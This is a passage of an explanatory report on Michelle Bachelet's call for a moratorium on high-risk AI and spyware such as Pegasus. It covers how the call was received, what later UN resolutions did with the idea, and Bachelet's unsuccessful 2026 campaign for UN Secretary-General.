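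The journalists worked from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers and forensic tests of some of the phones. They identified at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights defenders and over 600 politicians and officials as targets. A number on the list did not prove that the phone had been hacked, and the makers of Pegasus insisted that it was meant only for use against criminals and terrorists, according to UN News' *Pegasus*.

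Bachelet responded on 19 July in an OHCHR statement, *Use of spyware to surveil journalists and human rights defenders* (2021). She said that only investigations into serious crimes and grave security threats could justify such deep intrusion, and that if the allegations were even partly true, governments had crossed that line repeatedly and with impunity. She told them to end abusive surveillance immediately and to regulate the sale, transfer and use of the technology, but she did not ask for a moratorium.

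That was more cautious than her position a year earlier. In the protest report, she had supported a UN Special Rapporteur's call for states to stop granting export licences for surveillance technology. The halt would last until technical limits could confine the tools to lawful purposes, or until exports went only to countries where an independent court had to authorise their use.

She returned to the idea on 14 September 2021, the day before the AI report came out, at a hearing on Pegasus held by a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. "It is time for a pause," she said. The Wire's *Spyware Like Pegasus Is 'Incompatible With Human Rights'* reproduces the speech in full. She wanted governments to suspend sales and transfers of surveillance tools until they could guarantee "compliance with human rights standards". States would use the time to build export controls and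 strengthen their privacy laws. She also asked them to investigate cases of targeted surveillance impartially, inform the victims and help them seek redress.

This moratorium covered surveillance technology in general, not only spyware, but it did not cover use. A government that already owned Pegasus could have kept it, although Bachelet said that hacking on the reported scale could never be lawful. The condition for ending the moratorium was very hard to meet, because nobody can guarantee that a buyer will obey the law. In a speech in Geneva in April 2022, Bachelet (2022) asked for the same halt "until human rights protections are in place", a condition a government could meet.

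### The 2022 report on spyware and encryption

In its next report on privacy, dated 4 August 2022, OHCHR extended the proposed halt to cover use, asking for a moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of hacking tools until safeguards based on human rights were in place. Bachelet was still in office on that date but had left by the time the Human Rights Council discussed the report in September. Nada Al-Nashif, the acting High Commissioner, spoke publicly for it (International Diplomat, *Spyware and surveillance*, 2022). The Dutch delegation addressed its question in the Council to "Madam Acting High Commissioner", according to the text published by Netherlands and You (2022).

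After the moratorium, OHCHR would allow the authorities to hack a personal device only as a last resort. They would need a judge's approval in advance, a suspect, and a specific serious crime or grave threat to national security. But in the same report, OHCHR saw "strong arguments" that tools like Pegasus could affect the essence of the right to privacy, because they reach into people's private thoughts. If those arguments are right, no judge's approval could make such a tool lawful, and OHCHR should have asked for a ban. It seems to have left the question open.

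The report also defended encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Some governments want companies to build in a "back door" for investigators, but OHCHR objected that criminals and other states could use it too, which would make everyone less secure. The report was nearly as critical of client-side scanning, in which software checks the content on a person's device before encrypting it. This affects every user, and even an accurate scan would wrongly flag many innocent people, for the same reason as in the facial recognition example.

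Encryption strengthens the case for spyware, because police who cannot intercept a message may be able to read it only on the phone itself. OHCHR pointed to alternatives such as undercover work, better-resourced traditional policing and analysis of metadata, which records who contacted whom and when. If these fail, its rules still allow targeted hacking.

### How spyware differs from AI

A moratorium is in some ways easier to apply to spyware than to AI. Commercial spyware has one main function and is sold mainly to governments, so a government does not first have to decide which products are high-risk, as it does with AI. NSO reported that its customers were 60 government agencies in 45 countries. Spyware does not have to use AI, so a moratorium on high-risk AI systems would not necessarily have covered it.

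Spyware also needs different safeguards. SyRI, the Dutch welfare system, might have become acceptable with published indicators and outside checks, and a face-matching tool may become more accurate. Pegasus does harm mainly when it works as designed, so testing it for errors or bias would do little for a journalist whose government wants to find her sources. The safeguards that matter are rules on who may authorise an attack, against whom and on what evidence.

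A moratorium is harder to enforce on spyware than on facial recognition. People can see a camera van, but they seldom know that someone has hacked their phone, and the governments that would have to impose the moratorium are the ones buying the spyware. It is therefore more practical to intervene in sales and export licensing than in use, though only if states know who is selling. Spyware also harms people who aren't targeted, because it depends on security flaws, and a government that keeps a flaw secret to exploit it leaves everyone else who uses the same software exposed.

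### Controls on spyware since 2021

Governments have restricted some companies without adopting the general pause that Bachelet wanted. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli companies NSO Group and Candiru on an export blacklist, as Techdirt reported in *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). This made it hard for them to buy American technology but did not forbid them to sell spyware to other governments. The decision came less than two months after Bachelet's speech, but the timing is not evidence that she influenced it.

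Two years later, the committee she had addressed published *Pegasus and similar spyware and secret state surveillance* (Omtzigt, 2023), which reported mounting evidence that several Council of Europe member states had used Pegasus or similar tools for illegitimate purposes.

Export controls also miss part of the market. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies brokers and resellers as essential to the supply chain and their secrecy as a gap in current policy. A rule aimed at manufacturers may have little effect if a government can buy through an undisclosed intermediary.

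The main international effort is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France lead. In November 2026 the United States joined them in backing voluntary guidelines for companies that sell offensive cyber tools, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Human rights groups said the guidelines fell short. Two months earlier, *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) had urged states to work towards binding, enforceable rules.

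Bachelet's request for investigations and redress has fared no better in Europe. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reported in November 2026 that victims there face years of litigation and get few answers because governments invoke national security to keep their surveillance secret.

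## How was the call received, and what became of it?

Digital rights groups welcomed Bachelet's call. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, responded the same day with *UN Calls for Moratorium on Harmful AI, Establishment of Data Protection Legislation*. The response quotes the recommendation on the moratorium and the ban, and adds that EPIC has long advocated moratoriums on "particularly dangerous tools". It gives equal prominence to the report's call for data protection laws, which EPIC has also long sought.

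Evan Greer, director of the US campaign group Fight for the Future, also backed the moratorium but wanted to go further. Greer told ABC News that facial recognition and similar surveillance were comparable to nuclear and biological weapons, and argued that "it cannot be effectively regulated, it must be banned".

Both groups had wanted restrictions before Bachelet spoke. Their support gave her allies, but it is not evidence that she persuaded anyone.

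### Is a moratorium enough?

Greer also agreed with the 2021 report's proposal, which Greer described as an immediate, worldwide moratorium on the sale of facial recognition surveillance and other harmful AI. Someone who wants a permanent ban can consistently support a temporary halt as a first step. The disagreement would matter only once a government had put safeguards in place, because OHCHR would then allow some uses of facial recognition in public spaces to resume, while Greer would still want them banned.

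Which of them is right depends largely on what is wrong with the technology. Thorbecke cited a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that most facial recognition software on the market produced more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. Another study that year found that 81 per cent of the suspects flagged by the Metropolitan Police's system in London were innocent. In Michigan, police had arrested a Black man after software wrongly identified him as a shoplifting suspect.

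These are all errors, which support a moratorium better than a ban. Developers can reduce the gap between groups, and police can refuse to arrest anyone based on a match alone. The London figure is also weaker evidence against the software than it looks, since even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts in a large crowd. Greer's case for a ban would still apply after all these improvements, because it is based on how much power the technology gives its operators.

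The comparison with weapons only partly supports Greer's argument. States have banned biological weapons by treaty, but for decades they have mostly regulated nuclear weapons, through inspections and limits on who may have them. Face matching also has harmless uses, such as unlocking a phone, so legislators would have to define what they were banning, and they would face much the same difficulty with a moratorium.

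A better argument for a ban is that a government that has bought the cameras and trained its officers will want to find the safeguards adequate, and a ban takes that decision away from it. But a government that rejects a permanent ban might accept a temporary halt, and a halt at least gives police forces and their suppliers a reason to build the safeguards.

OHCHR wanted to ban some uses of AI, including government social scoring, so the objection that a moratorium is too weak applies only to systems it left out of the ban. Facial recognition is the hardest case among these. Under OHCHR's legal test, no measure may impair the essence of a right. Constantly identifying everyone in public arguably does, while brief searches for a named suspect probably do not. Banning particular uses therefore makes more sense than choosing one rule for the whole technology.

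### Vagueness, lost benefits and enforcement

Another objection is that "high risk" is too vague to act on. A hospital that buys diagnostic software could not tell from the recommendation whether it had to switch the software off. OHCHR left such questions to legislators, and the EU has since listed high-risk uses in its AI Act, but the Act took three years to go from proposal to law. A moratorium is meant to protect people before detailed rules exist, and at that stage there is no agreed list of high-risk uses.

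A government could deal with this by first halting a few uses for which it already has evidence of serious harm, publishing the list, and adding to it as regulators assess more systems. Systems not yet assessed would stay in use, but the rule would be much easier to obey.

The most serious drawback of a halt is that people lose whatever good the system would have done. At the launch, DW reported, Bachelet called AI's power to serve people "undeniable", but said the same of its capacity to feed human rights violations on an enormous scale, almost invisibly. She answered the objection on grounds of timing, saying "We cannot afford to continue playing catch-up regarding AI," and described the consequences of unregulated use as almost inevitable.

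How convincing that is depends on the system. A tax office that waits a year for a fraud detector loses money, some of which it may recover later, but if a hospital waits a year for a tool that detects cancer earlier, some patients may die. Both systems could count as high-risk, since both affect people's rights and can fail. A sensible moratorium would have to weigh the harm from delay in each case, but the recommendation doesn't call for this.

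A halt can also make it harder to gather the evidence needed to end it. NIST tested facial recognition software on stored photographs, and governments could continue such tests during a moratorium. The London study examined police trials with live cameras, which a strict halt on use would have prevented. Supervised trials with volunteers would provide some of the missing evidence, but they would reveal little about whether cameras deter people from protesting, because the volunteers have already agreed to be filmed.

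Bachelet also could not enforce a moratorium, and if a country acting alone stopped its companies from exporting the systems, foreign competitors could take their customers. This is a good reason to doubt that the call would bring about a worldwide halt, but a weaker reason for not making it, because most human rights recommendations begin without any means of enforcement and some later become law.

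### The idea in later UN resolutions

The Human Rights Council had its first chance to adopt the moratorium in October 2021, when it passed resolution 48/4 on privacy in the digital age. It did not do so, but it asked OHCHR for another report on privacy, which became the 2022 report on spyware and encryption. Council members negotiate such texts until enough of them can accept the wording, so the omission does not show which governments opposed the moratorium.

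The General Assembly came closer to Bachelet's call in March 2024. Resolution 78/265, which the United States had proposed, called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's enjoyment of their rights. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, and like the 2021 report, it is not legally binding.

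The first case is nearly identical to the systems that OHCHR wanted to ban. The second resembles the moratorium, with three differences. The Assembly wrote of "undue" rather than "high" risk, so a government can decide that a serious risk is worth taking. It did not mention sales, so a state could stop using a system at home and still let its companies export it. It also did not say that the halt ends once safeguards are in place. This omission makes the text stricter as written, although a government that fixes a system could presumably argue that the risk is no longer undue.

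The resolution therefore keeps the substance of the ban but softens the moratorium into a general duty to stop. The similar wording suggests that the drafters may have known OHCHR's recommendation, or later UN texts that drew on it, but this alone does not prove influence. Many governments were working on AI rules by 2024, and the idea that states should not use systems that violate existing law could easily have come from more than one source.

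In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging UN agreement. They committed to safeguards against human rights harm from digital technology, and agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue on governing it. They left out the moratorium but kept much of what Bachelet wanted to happen during it, including due diligence and oversight, while the technology stays in use. Bachelet had taken the same approach in 2019, before she first proposed a halt.

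### Volker Türk's warnings

OHCHR supported the idea for longer. Volker Türk succeeded Bachelet as High Commissioner in October 2022. At an event during the Council's session in July 2023, he called for AI technologies that cannot comply with human rights law to be banned, or suspended until adequate safeguards exist. His wording kept the moratorium but blurred the 2021 report's useful distinction between systems to ban and systems to suspend.

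In June 2026, the office reported on states' duties across the AI life cycle, a theme it had already raised in 2021.

Three months later Türk gave a much darker warning, that the advance of AI put all human rights at risk. According to *La ONU advierte que todos los derechos humanos "están en riesgo"* (2026), from the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa, he said agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, was accelerating wars and could lead to the launch of weapons of mass destruction. Cooperativa noted that AI companies were themselves calling for a halt to AI's rapid advance.

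In 2021 OHCHR had concentrated on present harm, but Türk was now also warning about a possible catastrophe. The 2021 proposal is poorly suited to that danger. Armed forces can often keep their systems secret, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a government had stopped using one. The Assembly's 2024 resolution does not help either, because it covers only the non-military use of AI. The companies were concerned about the pace of AI development, and Bachelet had never asked anyone to pause development.

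### Bachelet's campaign for Secretary-General

Bachelet had a chance to take the proposal further when she ran to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. Gabriel Boric's government in Chile nominated her jointly with Brazil and Mexico in February 2026, according to Teletica's *Bachelet renuncia a candidatura a secretaria general de la ONU* (2026).

Bachelet did not make the moratorium part of her platform. *Vision Statement* discusses AI under sustainable development, grouping it with biotechnology and data analytics as a source of "unprecedented opportunities" for education, health and climate resilience. It proposes that the UN host a dialogue to keep innovation respectful of human rights and useful to everyone. The chapter on human rights covers funding, support for local activists and the rights of women and girls, but does not mention AI.

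Her answers to governments were similar. On 21 April 2026 she took questions for three hours in the General Assembly, and the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Michelle Bachelet Jeria*, contains one concrete proposal for using AI. Mauritania's delegate asked about climate change and hunger in the Sahel, and she replied that AI could help farmers understand changes in the weather and make better decisions. When Andorra's delegate asked how AI might improve the UN's language services, she said suitable technology could help but spoke mostly about money for translators and interpreters. Peru's delegate listed AI governance among the emerging threats to peace, and she answered with general remarks about prevention and a more specific one about organised crime.

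At the same hearing, Namibia's delegate complained that Bachelet's vision statement ignored the Pact for the Future. She replied that she valued the Pact and would implement it. The Pact includes the Global Digital Compact, so her promise committed her, at least indirectly, to the governments' approach of safeguards without a moratorium.

On 23 July she joined five other candidates for a televised debate. One of the moderators named the "disruptive advance of artificial intelligence" as a problem the next Secretary-General would face. Bachelet spoke in her opening statement of armed conflict, inequality, the climate crisis and disregard for human rights, but not of AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*.

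None of this contradicts what she had argued in 2021. She had always accepted that AI could do good, and weather forecasts for farmers are very different from police surveillance. But her emphasis had changed, perhaps because she was now seeking to become Secretary-General. A candidate for that job needs the support of at least nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, with no veto from the five permanent ones, and has little to gain by asking those governments to stop using and selling profitable technology.

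Bachelet would probably have denied that she was holding back. In the July debate she said that as head of UN Women she had gone ahead with a decision even though a donor threatened to withdraw all its funds, which it then did. She also said that as High Commissioner she had released documents that governments had pressed her to withhold.

Bachelet sounded closer to her 2021 position in an interview with Alexander Heffner, an American television host making a programme about her for the US public broadcaster PBS. Heffner described the conversation in a letter supporting her candidacy, *Carta a la directora*, which the Chilean magazine The Clinic published in Spanish on 16 September 2026. "Before developing this," she told him, "ask yourself how it might affect human rights." She did not think Silicon Valley was doing so. Heffner added that she wanted governments to protect workers from being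 displaced by AI.

The remark concerns development, an earlier stage than the sale and use covered by the moratorium. It resembles her advice to companies in November 2019 to build in safeguards from the start. Heffner went much further, presenting her as the leader who could put a brake on AI and protect humanity from extinction, but the words he quoted from her do not mention extinction or a halt.

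By then her campaign was failing. Chile's new president, José Antonio Kast, had withdrawn the country's support, and at the April hearing she had introduced herself as the nominee of Brazil and Mexico. The Security Council tests support for candidates in secret straw polls. In the first, on 30 July, she came fourth of seven, with six votes in favour and five against, according to T13's *Trasfondo* (2026). In the second, on 21 August, she had two votes in favour, six against and seven abstentions. CNN Chile's *Nuevo golpe a la candidatura de Bachelet* (2026) reported that one member supported her and eleven opposed her in the third poll, which Chilevisión's *Candidatura de Bachelet a la ONU sufre nuevo revés* (2026) dates to 18 September.

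She withdrew the next day. In a video, she said some people would think the times were wrong for a candidacy like hers, but she did not regret it. She also took credit for promoting the idea that the next Secretary-General should be a Latin American woman. Teletica reported that she had lost momentum after Kast withdrew Chile's support. The ballots were secret, so they do not show whether her human rights record, let alone her views on AI, lost her votes.

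By 4 December 2026, the Security Council had not chosen the next secretary-general from the eight candidates, and Guterres was due to leave at the end of the month, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).
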